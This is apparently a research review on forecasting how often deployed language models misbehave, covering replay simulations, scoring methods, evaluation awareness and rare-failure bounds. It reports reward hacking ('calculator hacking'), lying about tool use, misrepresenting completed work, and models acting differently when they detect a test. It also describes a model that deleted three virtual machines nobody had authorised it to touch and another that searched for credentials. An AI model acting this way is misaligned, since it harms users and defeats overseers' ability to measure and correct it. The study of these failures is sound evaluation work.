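Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the scores couldn't show whether the rate would rise or fall. The simulation got all three right, but on little evidence. For GPT-5.4, the simulated extremism rate rose from 0.8 to 1.3 per 100,000, which is about what one and two flagged responses in a sample of 200,000 would give. Neither method did much better than guessing on the 14 changes smaller than 1.5x. The simulation got 8 of them right and the Challenging Prompts got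 9.

The simulation also forecast the rates themselves. Across 60 pairs, the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91. OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5x, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger.

A correlation of 0.91 shows that the method can separate common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour. That is fairly easy, because GPT-5.4's production rates differ by a factor of up to 146 and misbehaviour that is common in one model is usually common in the next. The published GPT-5.4 rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the persistence forecast, with a median error of about 1.5x for both. The simulation's worst error was 21x, compared with about 5x for persistence, and all five of the simulation's errors above 2x were underestimates.

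### Scoring the forecasts

For the preregistered tests, the researchers used the binomial negative log-likelihood, in which a lower score means a less surprising outcome. When failures are rare, the term log(1 − f) in its formula is very close to −f. For a forecast f and an observed rate r, the score per response is then approximately

score ≈ f − r · ln f

This is smallest when f equals r, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving an honest estimate. To compare the simulation's forecast f with a baseline forecast b, subtract the baseline's score:

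difference ≈ r · ln(b / f) + f − b

A negative difference favours the simulation. For calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a calculation as a web search, the observed rate was 35.2 per 100,000 responses. The simulation predicted 1.7 and persistence predicted 11.0. The difference is 35.2 × ln(11.0 / 1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56 per 100,000 (57.0 with unrounded rates).

The table shows six of the 20 categories. Rates and score differences are per 100,000 responses.

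| | GPT-5.4 outcome | Simulation | Persistence | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 322.3 | 127.2 | 267.7 | +99.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 1.7 | 11.0 | +57.0 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 36.5 | 56.0 | +7.6 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.9 | −1.4 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 25.1 | 17.9 | −6.0 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 198.2 | 65.0 | −97.4 |

The simulation's clearest success was its forecast of lying about tools. The rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the forecast came within 5% of the new rate. But the differences across all 20 categories add up to +64.6, so the persistence forecast scored better overall.

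Williams and colleagues used a sign-flip test to judge whether such a total could be due to chance. If neither method were better, each category's difference would be as likely to be positive as negative. The test therefore calculates the total for every combination of signs and counts how many are at least as favourable to the simulation as the observed total. For example, suppose three categories had differences of −4, −2 and +1, for a total of −5. The eight combinations of signs give totals of −7, −5, −3, −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Two of the eight are −5 or lower, so the p-value is 2/8, or 0.25.

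With 20 categories there are about a million combinations, and 66% of them were at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual result. The study therefore doesn't support its main hypothesis, that deployment simulation forecasts better than the previous model's rates, but it doesn't show that the simulation is worse either. The differences for fabricated facts, lying about tools and calculator hacking are so large that these three categories mostly determine the outcome. To get a p-value below 0.05, the simulation would have had to forecast all three more accurately than the previous model's rates did.

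The simulation had a smaller multiplicative error than persistence in 11 of the 20 categories. These included 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by at least 1.5x, and 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues point out that many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, which favours persistence, and that their simulation has a bias that affects even categories where little changed.

That split favors the simulation because a category belongs to the first group only if the persistence forecast was wrong by at least 1.5x, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be. A developer could still use the simulation to warn of large changes, but its errors are sometimes large enough that it would give a false warning or miss a real change.

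The simulation did better against the Challenging Prompts, with the better score in 6 of 9 categories. Of the 512 possible combinations of signs, 24 were at least as favourable to the simulation, which gives a p-value of 0.047. Almost all of its lead came from three categories in which the converted test scores were far too low. For non-violent wrongdoing, for example, the forecast from those scores was 0.7 per 100,000, and the observed rate was 11.4.

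### Corrections after preregistration

Williams and colleagues changed the analysis twice, and the results depend on which version one uses. Their comparison of the versions gives these figures:

| Version | Wins over persistence | p | Wins over Challenging Prompts | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| 20 April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
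| Final, corrected after they saw the outcomes | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic simulation, which the team finished after GPT-5.4's release, too late to inform the release decision. Nobody on the team inspected the outcomes until 21 April, so the forecasts could not have been fitted to them.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes. One was in the code that converted Challenging Prompts scores into rates, and fixing it improved those forecasts. The other was that they had miscopied GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. GPT-5.4's rate turned out to be 322.3, so the copying error made the persistence forecast look much worse than it was. By the formula above, correcting it moved the score difference for fabricated facts from about −121 to +100, which accounts for the entire change in the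 total from −156 in April to +65 in the final version.

Both corrections made the simulation perform worse, and nothing suggests that the researchers chose them to improve the result. But because they made the changes after seeing the outcomes, they do not describe the simulation's better final performance than the Challenging Prompts as confirmatory. Only the March forecasts were made before the release, and they did not beat either baseline at the usual 0.05 threshold.

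### The case of calculator hacking

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to score highly in training without doing what its developers intended. OpenAI reports that its rate in GPT-5.1 was the highest of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. Their automated audit detected it when they retrospectively replayed GPT-5 conversations with GPT-5.1. GPT-5 had not behaved this way, but the replay could still reveal the problem because it took only the requests from the old conversations and had GPT-5.1 generate new responses. A developer writing a conventional test would have had to think of calculator hacking first.

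Williams and colleagues call this limited evidence that the audit works, because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. They had also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment above a rate of about 3 per 100,000, and an audit of its live traffic found none. That fits the prediction, but it is weak evidence that the audit would detect a second new behaviour if there were one.

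The simulation was much worse at predicting how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. It forecast a drop to less than a sixth of GPT-5.2's production rate, but the rate roughly tripled, reaching 21 times the forecast. The researchers attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, rather than to changes in what people asked. A developer who relied on the forecast might have thought the problem was nearly solved and stopped working on it.

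### Simulating tools

Calculator hacking depends on a browser, and more and more requests involve tools. These requests are hard to replay because the result of a web search or a command depends on the state of websites and files at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems could also cause the harm that the developer is trying to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex, the company's coding agent. The model that simulated the tools had four kinds of help:

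- It could see the original session. If the new model gave the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same result, including any temporary fault. Such faults matter because they often lead to misbehaviour.
- It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time of the session, and could run commands on it.
- It could search a database of commands and results from other sessions.
- It could read from network services but not change anything on them.

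To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated ending to the same session and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the four kinds of help and 49.5% of the time with all of them, which is close to the 50% expected from guessing. OpenAI also reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it misbehaved at rates close to those in the real ones.

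This shows that simulated tools can be realistic enough to fool one judge. The forecasts for ChatGPT did not use this method, so the results don't show whether it would have prevented the error on calculator hacking.

### Replaying old public conversations

Researchers outside the company can't use its private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the test with WildChat. This dataset contains conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to have their chats published. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each continued 100,000 of these conversations.

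Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44x, compared with 1.75x for recent production data, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00014). They also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. These are good results for conversations that are two to three years old. An outside group could use the conversations to tell whether a problem affects 10 or 100 responses in 100,000, but not whether it has grown by half.

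Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. When the researchers hid it from the grader, the average error in the deception categories rose from 2.5x to 3.1x, but the difference was not statistically significant.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports a wider version of the test, with somewhat worse results. It adds GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and uses a slightly different list of 19 categories. The average error in the deception categories was 3.6x with the chain of thought and 4.0x without it. Across all categories, 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the production rate, and the correlation was 0.65. These figures differ from the earlier ones because they cover different models.

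WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one. It was much less accurate for the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks, such as fabricated facts and misrepresenting completed work. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses probably account for much of this figure, because these six are among the eight categories behind the 3.6x average, which would have been far higher if errors of that size were typical.

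The weakness probably arises because WildChat contains little of this kind of use. About 67% of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. The production rates in the comparison also came from ChatGPT, where long tasks with tools are less common than in Codex, so WildChat could be an even poorer guide for coding agents.

Public conversations let researchers compare models from different companies on the same inputs. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 to flag responses as misaligned. They then compared the resulting ranking of models with one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that uses invented conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour. The 11 models in both rankings were in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

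The agreement may mean that ordinary conversations reveal something about dangerous behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that both rankings mainly reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They acknowledge too that GPT-5.4 may have favoured other OpenAI models. A ranking is not a forecast of production rates, and checking such a forecast would require the other companies' private traffic. WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models best because it consists of ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues encourage other laboratories to run the same check on their own models.

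### Forecasts in later system cards

Williams and colleagues argue that safety evaluations should be forecasts "with post-release scorecards". OpenAI has since published several forecasts but has had trouble producing the scorecards.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) uses GPT-5.4's traffic to forecast, for example, that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 responses would violate the harassment policy. The figure covers the model alone, and OpenAI expected a lower rate in the live product because of its other safeguards. OpenAI described the method as experimental and sometimes significantly biased. In the simulation, GPT-5.5 also appeared to fabricate more facts than GPT-5.4, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused false positives.

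Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three new models. OpenAI predicted that disallowed content would be about as common as with GPT-5.5, with statistically significant changes in two categories. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and poor responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. Among the deceptive behaviours, misrepresenting completed work would fall by about 30% and concealing uncertainty by 10%. OpenAI used a significance threshold of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of comparisons. If it tested about 20 categories, as in the study, up to two of these four results could be expected by chance.

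The card does not score the GPT-5.5 forecasts because OpenAI says it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with production rates. In April, OpenAI had forecast a harassment rate of 56 per 100,000 for GPT-5.5. Its forecast for Sol was 8.6, but it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models, so the new simulation's rate for GPT-5.5 must also have been far below 56. Most of the apparent improvement from 56 to 8.6 therefore came from the change in measurement rather than the change in model.

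OpenAI tested the new simulation by having GPT-5.5 replay its own traffic, and it reports how closely the results matched GPT-5.5's production rates in place of a score. The median error was 1.2x for disallowed content and 1.5x for misaligned behaviour. This is an easier test than forecasting a new model, because the requests come from the same period as the outcomes. OpenAI also saw no calculator hacking in Sol's simulated responses, but the GPT-5.4 forecast was wrong about this behaviour, so the finding needs confirmation from live traffic.

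OpenAI had one partial success with coding agents. Its simulation predicted that Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5 in the company's internal work. Monitoring during Sol's internal use then found increases of similar size, but OpenAI gives no figures for them, so the size of the error is unknown. In one case, a user authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

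The safety and alignment sections of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra card include a simulation of internal coding work, but no forecast for ChatGPT traffic and no score for the GPT-5.6 forecasts. Astra had fewer serious flags than Sol, and it had minor flags on 13.6% of tasks, compared with 19.5% for Sol. But it searched for passwords and other credentials more often. OpenAI had raised the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, so these rates can't be compared directly with those in the previous card.

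The simulated tools were also easier to recognise than in the original study. For Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol picked the simulated ending as the real one 42.6% of the time, compared with 49.5% for GPT-5.4, the judge in the earlier test. Sol may be better at spotting simulations, in which case the 49.5% was partly due to the limits of the earlier judge.

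## Why a model behaves differently in a test and in use

Reweighting and replay bring the mix of test inputs closer to live use, but they don't correct for a model that responds differently to the same input once it is live. This is behaviour shift, the term Σ q(x) · (b(x) − a(x)) in the gap between test and production. Behaviour shift has two likely causes even if nobody changes the model after testing. The model may recognise a test and act differently in it, or the software around the model in the test may differ from that in the live product.

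A simple formula shows when recognition distorts a forecast. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate v when it takes a conversation for a test and at rate u when it doesn't. It takes a share t of test conversations for tests and, by mistake, a share l of live ones. The test rate is then t · v + (1 − t) · u, the production rate is l · v + (1 − l) · u, and the gap between them is

production rate − test rate = (t − l) · (u − v)

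The gap disappears if the model is equally likely to think it is being tested in test and live conversations, or if it behaves the same whether or not it thinks so. So a test can give an accurate rate even when the model recognizes it, as long as this doesn't change the model's behavior. Researchers have measured how often models think they are being tested (t and l) fairly well, but know much less about how much that belief changes their behavior (u − v).

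### How often models recognise a test

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- Detection: a separate run of GPT-5.2 read the whole conversation and classified it as real use or a test.
- Stated awareness: a monitor read the model's chain of thought and looked for explicit reasoning that someone was evaluating its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.
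- Metagaming: another monitor looked for any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might like.

They applied these measures to live conversations, to replayed ones and to six groups of traditional tests. Two groups were alignment tests, which check whether a model schemes against its developers or cheats on its tasks. The other four tested ability in subjects such as mathematics and programming.

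| | Traditional tests | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Stated awareness (alignment tests only) | 1.20–26.80% | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

Replayed conversations came within a factor of 2.6 of live ones on all three measures. GPT-5.2 classified replayed and live conversations as tests at almost the same rate, which OpenAI reports was 5.1% for the replays.

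Using the detection rates for t and l gives a t − l of at least 0.93 for traditional tests and about −0.003 for replay. Suppose a model misbehaves 20 times per 100,000 responses when it believes a conversation is real and 10 times when it believes it is in a test. Its production rate would be 19.5 per 100,000. A traditional test would give about 10, roughly half the production rate, while replay would give 19.5.

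That example assumes that a model notices whatever it could detect if asked. The detector was asked directly whether each conversation was a test, but a model working on a task may never consider the question. In one group of tests, GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in only 0.84% of responses, although the detector recognised nearly every conversation as a test. The value of t that matters for behaviour could lie anywhere between those two figures, because a model may notice a test without mentioning it in writing.

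Detection rates depend heavily on which tests and which live conversations a researcher compares. GPT-5.2 seems to have relied on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request to put the answer in a file called "solution.py". The live conversations it misclassified were mostly ones in which people were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a harder mixture of 413 test conversations and 333 real ones. It scored them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test looks more like a test to the model than a randomly chosen real conversation does, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with OpenAI's between 0.78 and 0.83. GPT-5.2's results in the other study correspond to about 0.97. In each company's line of models, the newest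 scored highest, so a developer who estimated t on an old model would probably underestimate it for the next one.

Some of a model's ability to tell a test from real use is only sensitivity to format. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, tested 37 open models. The best AUROC was 0.714 on ordinary chat transcripts, but fell to 0.622 on prompts where benchmark formatting no longer coincided with being a test. One version of Google's Gemma 2 dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* reports that probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, also responded mostly to the structured layout of benchmarks.

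A model's behaviour can change because it recognises that it is in a test or because it merely reacts to multiple-choice formatting, and the distinction matters little to a forecaster. But a developer can remove formatting cues by taking inputs from real traffic, which is probably why replay did so well on GPT-5.2's detection measure.

Replay may leave a subtler cue in the style of the model that wrote the original conversation. Li and colleagues found that every judge rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model that wrote a conversation explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. When the researchers had other models rewrite up to nine of the last messages, the original model's identity still explained 8.4% to 11.3%. In a forecast, the new model continues a conversation that an older model began,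 so the older model's style could affect how real the conversation seems.

The comparison on GPT-5.2 can't rule this out, because GPT-5.2 was replaying its own conversations. The GPT-5.4 forecasts provide a small check. For stated awareness, one of the 20 categories, the replay of GPT-5.2's conversations predicted a rate of 2.7 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the production rate was 2.2. GPT-5.2's own rate had been 10.3, so replay correctly predicted a large fall.

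### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Recognizing a test could raise or lower a model's measured rate. The model might behave better because it expects a grader to reward caution, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, named after people's tendency to act differently when observed, mentions both aiming to pass the test and complying more readily with harmful requests.

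Most of the evidence concerns refusals. Researchers at the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that open models stated awareness of being tested in about 3% to 6% of responses to safety tests. Those responses refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often than the others, according to *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, a follow-up on the LessWrong forum. Even if awareness caused the whole difference, it would raise the overall refusal rate by at most 0.06 × 18, or about one point. That is a small distortion for a test in which models refuse a third or half of the requests, but the estimate covers only awareness that models state.

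Suspecting a test may not cause the whole gap in refusals, because the prompts that make a model suspect a test are often ones it would refuse anyway. The follow-up therefore compared responses to the same question in which the model did and didn't say it suspected a test, at successive stages of training. The refusal gap varied widely between stages. It seemed to grow during the final stage, reinforcement learning, when the model also became about 1.5 times as likely to say it suspected a test. A gap measured on one version of a model may therefore be wrong for the next.

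A model's refusal rate also depends on what it thinks a test is for. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) collected 500 responses from the open model Qwen3-32B to each of 55 harmful requests, chosen because they often made it suspect a test. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it thought the user was testing its abilities, and 79.8% when it thought the user was testing its safety. Some of the 45-point gap between the first and last figures comes from the mix of prompts, since the gap shrinks to 35 points when each prompt counts equally.

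To check for a causal effect, Zhuang and Aranguri inserted a short remark about a test into reasoning that hadn't mentioned one, then let the model continue. In their main comparison, the model's refusal rate was 21.9 percentage points higher after a remark about a safety test than after one about an ability test. A single rate of evaluation awareness is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a test score. If a developer makes a test less recognisable and awareness falls by half, the refusal rate could change a lot or hardly at all, depending on which kind of awareness fell.

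*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which Anthropic weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then said less often that it thought it was being tested, and it misbehaved more. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5 had behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

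However, the same internal activity may also support safe behaviour directly. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons in the open model QwQ-32B that were unusually active or inactive when it wrote about being in a test. When they held these neurons at their usual level, the model almost stopped writing about being in a test and refused fewer harmful requests. But refusals also fell, from 56.5% to 46.4%, on questions where the model hadn't mentioned a test before the intervention.

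Feng and colleagues then divided the fall in refusals among three causes. The missing statements accounted for only 4% to 10% of it. About half came from the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, which does not depend on test awareness. Unspoken awareness accounted for at most the remaining 39% to 47%, which may include other internal changes. If Sonnet 4.5 has a similar overlap, the increase in misbehaviour overstates how much its good conduct depended on awareness.

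The small share for the statements fits other evidence that they are a poor guide to what a model has recognised. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found an internal signal in each of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. At least 93.9% of the responses contained no sign of awareness of being tested, and the signal's strength barely predicted which responses contained one. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and in four of the six models was no higher than for a randomly chosen signal.

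In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints (optional labels in Python code) more often in tests than in ordinary use. They then regenerated parts of the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. The models still used more type hints in tests, by 7.0% in the main model and 65.3% in a smaller one. A developer therefore can't correct a test score by discarding the responses that mention a test.

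Nayan and colleagues varied the prompt's description of the situation. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of plain harmful requests, 13.2% of those with a statement that a grader would assess the response, and 12.2% of those with a statement that the situation was real. Models may therefore become more cautious whenever a prompt draws attention to the stakes.

A fall in refusals doesn't always mean that a model helps with more harmful requests. When Nayan and colleagues described tasks to one DeepSeek model as hypothetical, refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but compliance rose only from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers, so the size of the behaviour shift depends on how a grader labels those answers. The researchers also compared models on several measures of detection, behaviour and internal signals, and only 1 of the 15 correlations between the measures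 was statistically significant.

No one knows a value of u − v that a developer could use to correct a test score, and the difference varies with the model, the stage of training and the kind of test. The studies also measured refusals in the tens of per cent on provocative prompts, rather than failures that occur a few times per 100,000 ordinary responses. For now, making t − l small, as replay does, is safer than estimating u − v and adjusting for it.

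Awareness of being tested is also unlikely to explain why GPT-5.4 failed so much more often on the Challenging Prompts than in live use. If the model had behaved better because it recognised the test, that would have lowered its failure rates there.

### Splitting the error between environment and requests

A replayed model also runs in an imitation of the live product. To measure the effect of any differences, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was live and had it replay its own conversations. In their notation, this is 5.4 → 5.4, and the forecast made from GPT-5.2's conversations is 5.4 → 5.2. They then made three comparisons:

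- Environment error compares 5.4 → 5.4 with production. The model and the mix of requests are the same, so the difference comes from the simulation.
- Prefix error compares 5.4 → 5.2 with 5.4 → 5.4. The model and the simulation are the same, so the difference comes from the conversations.
- Full forecast error compares 5.4 → 5.2 with production.

The first two multiply to give the third:

production / (5.4 → 5.2) = [production / (5.4 → 5.4)] × [(5.4 → 5.4) / (5.4 → 5.2)]

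This is the earlier split into behaviour shift and input shift, using ratios instead of differences. The environment factor also includes any effect of evaluation awareness, because a model might answer the same requests differently if it detects that they are being replayed.

The table gives an example using the published rates for GPT-5.2, expressed per 100,000 responses. A factor above 1 means that a change in the conversations or the environment raised the rate, and a factor below 1 means that the change lowered it.

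| | Forecast (5.2 → 5.1) | Own conversations (5.2 → 5.2) | Production | Prefix factor | Environment factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 29.2 | 37.6 | 56.0 | 1.29 | 1.49 |
| Hate | 27.6 | 14.3 | 17.8 | 0.52 | 1.24 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 6.2 | 26.2 | 24.9 | 4.23 | 0.95 |

For harassment, both factors are above 1, and together they made the forecast too low by a factor of 1.29 × 1.49 = 1.92. For hate, they partly cancel because the newer conversations nearly halved the simulated rate, but the live product had a higher rate than the simulation. The forecast was therefore too high by a factor of only 1.55. A developer who looked only at this final error would overestimate the simulation's accuracy, and the errors might not cancel in a later forecast.

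For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, no category would have been off by more than about 2.5x, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21x error on calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the replayed responses with different software from that used to serve live users. They have since corrected this. OpenAI considers the result good news because improving a simulation is easier than predicting what people will ask.

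That may be too optimistic as a general rule. In the published GPT-5.2 figures, the conversations contributed more error than the environment in seven of nine categories of disallowed content. Some of those categories contain only a handful of failures, but for violent wrongdoing the two simulated rates represent roughly 12 and 52 failures, if each replay covered about 200,000 responses. That difference is far too large to be chance. Changes to the simulation between the two replays could explain part of it. Otherwise, the requests changed enough between two neighbouring releases to make a forecast wrong by a factor of four, even with a perfect environment.

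A developer can calculate the full split only after release, because it requires the new model's own traffic. Before then, the developer can measure the current model's environment error by having that model replay its own conversations. This helps identify which categories the simulation handles badly, though a new model may use its tools differently and run into other faults.

### Simulated tools for coding agents

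Coding agents make the environment harder to reproduce because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and each may depend on files that an earlier call changed. The language model described earlier, which simulated the tools, had aids such as the original session and a copy of the code. Together, these aids raised the rate at which its simulated endings passed for real from 11.6% to 49.5%.

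Each aid that the researchers tested on its own improved realism, and combining them improved it further. The original session helps most when the new model takes nearly the same steps as the old one. If the new model tries another approach, the simulator has to work from the code or invent something plausible. A forecast may therefore be least reliable for sessions where the new model behaves most differently from the old one.

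The comparison was demanding because GPT-5.4 had produced the real endings and GPT-5.5 the simulated ones, so the judge could look for differences between the models as well as faults in the tools. But it was also lenient, because the final simulator was well adapted to one particular judge, which was based on GPT-5.4. The team had alternately improved the instructions for the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. The sample also included only sessions for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, and these may be easier to simulate than the rest.

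Even a score near 50% doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because it is an average over all sessions and misbehaviour is rare. Suppose a judge can't tell a simulator's endings from real ones in 99% of sessions but always can in the other 1%. The judge would choose the simulated endings 0.99 × 50% = 49.5% of the time, the same score as in the study. If the 1% were the sessions in which a tool fails unexpectedly, the simulator could miss much of the misbehaviour, since such failures often lead to it.

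A reply in the online discussion of the study by Williams and colleagues says that models mention being tested when a tool returns an error or a file has changed since they last read it, both in live use and in simulation. The reply suggests that ordinary replay, without simulated tools, produces less stated awareness of being tested than live use because it contains fewer of these surprises. A lower rate of awareness in a simulation can therefore indicate that the simulation lacks surprises that occur in live use.

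Replaying GPT-5.4's own coding sessions, which applies the environment comparison to coding agents, produced rates of misbehaviour close to the real ones. This supports the forecast better than the judge's score does, because it directly measures what the developer wants to predict. However, it does not measure the prefix error, and employees may give a more capable agent longer or riskier tasks than they gave the last one.

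## Forecasting failures too rare to appear in the test

Even a perfectly realistic replay can measure only the failures that occur in it. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations has about a 10% chance of containing one, but a service that handles a billion would have about 100. A developer needs to know what failure rates a test with no failures rules out, and whether the test results contain any other information about failures that didn't occur.

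### What zero failures rule out

If the true failure rate is r, one response is harmless with probability 1 − r, and N independent responses are all harmless with probability (1 − r)^N. The 95% upper bound on r is the rate at which a clean test would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − r)^N = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives N · ln(1 − r) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small r, ln(1 − r) is very close to −r, so

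r ≈ 3 / N

After 100,000 responses with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 per 100,000, which would mean 30,000 failures in a billion responses. To lower that upper bound to 1 in 10 million, a developer would need 30 million responses with no failures.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators expect companies to use it for side effects that no trial patient had.

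The bound is much higher than a best guess such as the Jeffreys estimate, which is 0.5 per 100,000 for the same clean test. The bound also rises with the confidence that the developer wants. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the Clopper–Pearson interval, which splits the permitted error, α, between an upper and a lower limit. With no failures in N responses, the upper limit is 1 − (α/2)^(1/N). For 100,000 responses, that is 3.7 per 100,000 at 95% confidence and 5.3 at 99%.

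All these bounds assume independent responses. Suppose the 100,000 responses came from 1,000 prompts, with 100 responses each. If 0.3% of production prompts always cause a failure, a random set of 1,000 would still contain none of them 5% of the time. The production failure rate could then be 300 per 100,000, a hundred times the bound.

Finding no failures also depends on how many the grader catches. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a trial's investigators looked for side effects before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If a grader catches only 80% of failures and finds none in 100,000 responses, the true rate could be as high as 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 per 100,000.

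### The threshold for new kinds of failure

Williams and colleagues used similar reasoning to set the threshold for their prediction that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misalignment. The exact figure, 2.86 per 100,000, is the lowest rate that they expected their audit to detect reliably. They calculated it from four numbers:

- The audit covers about 700,000 conversations.
- It finds any new kind of misalignment that appears at least ten times.
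- There are at most ten new kinds.
- The chance of missing any of them should be at most 5%.

The chance of missing at least one of ten kinds is no more than the sum of the ten separate chances, so each kind may have a 0.5% chance of being missed. The threshold is the lowest rate θ for which

P(fewer than 10 occurrences in N conversations) ≤ 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

The count of a rare event approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean N · θ. When the mean is 20, the count is below ten about 0.5% of the time. With N = 700,000, the threshold for θ is therefore 20 / 700,000, or 2.86 per 100,000.

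This threshold is close to the bound from 100,000 clean responses, even though the sample is seven times larger, mostly because the rule requires ten occurrences. If one occurrence were enough and there were only one new kind, the threshold would be 3 / 700,000, or 0.4 per 100,000. Under the full rule, a pre-release simulation of 200,000 responses would have a threshold of 10 per 100,000.

The second number in the list assumes that the audit never misses a new kind of failure that appears at least ten times. Suppose it misses one in five such kinds no matter how often they appear, perhaps because the responses look normal. The chance of missing a given new kind is then at least 20%, even with more traffic. The only evidence of how reliably the audit catches new kinds is its detection of calculator hacking.

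### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Some inputs are closer to causing a failure than others, but a count of zero failures does not show this difference. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each query's elicitation probability, which is the chance that it produces a given bad response, or a(x) in the earlier formulas. A query that fails once in 10,000 attempts will almost certainly look harmless in a test with one response per query, but researchers can estimate its probability by sampling many responses. For one specific response, they can calculate the probability directly from those the model assigns to each word.

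The method then extrapolates from the riskiest test queries to the riskiest live ones:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. For a deployment of n queries, find the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a.
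5. Convert this score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For many distributions, the logarithm of S is nearly linear in ψ once ψ is large enough.

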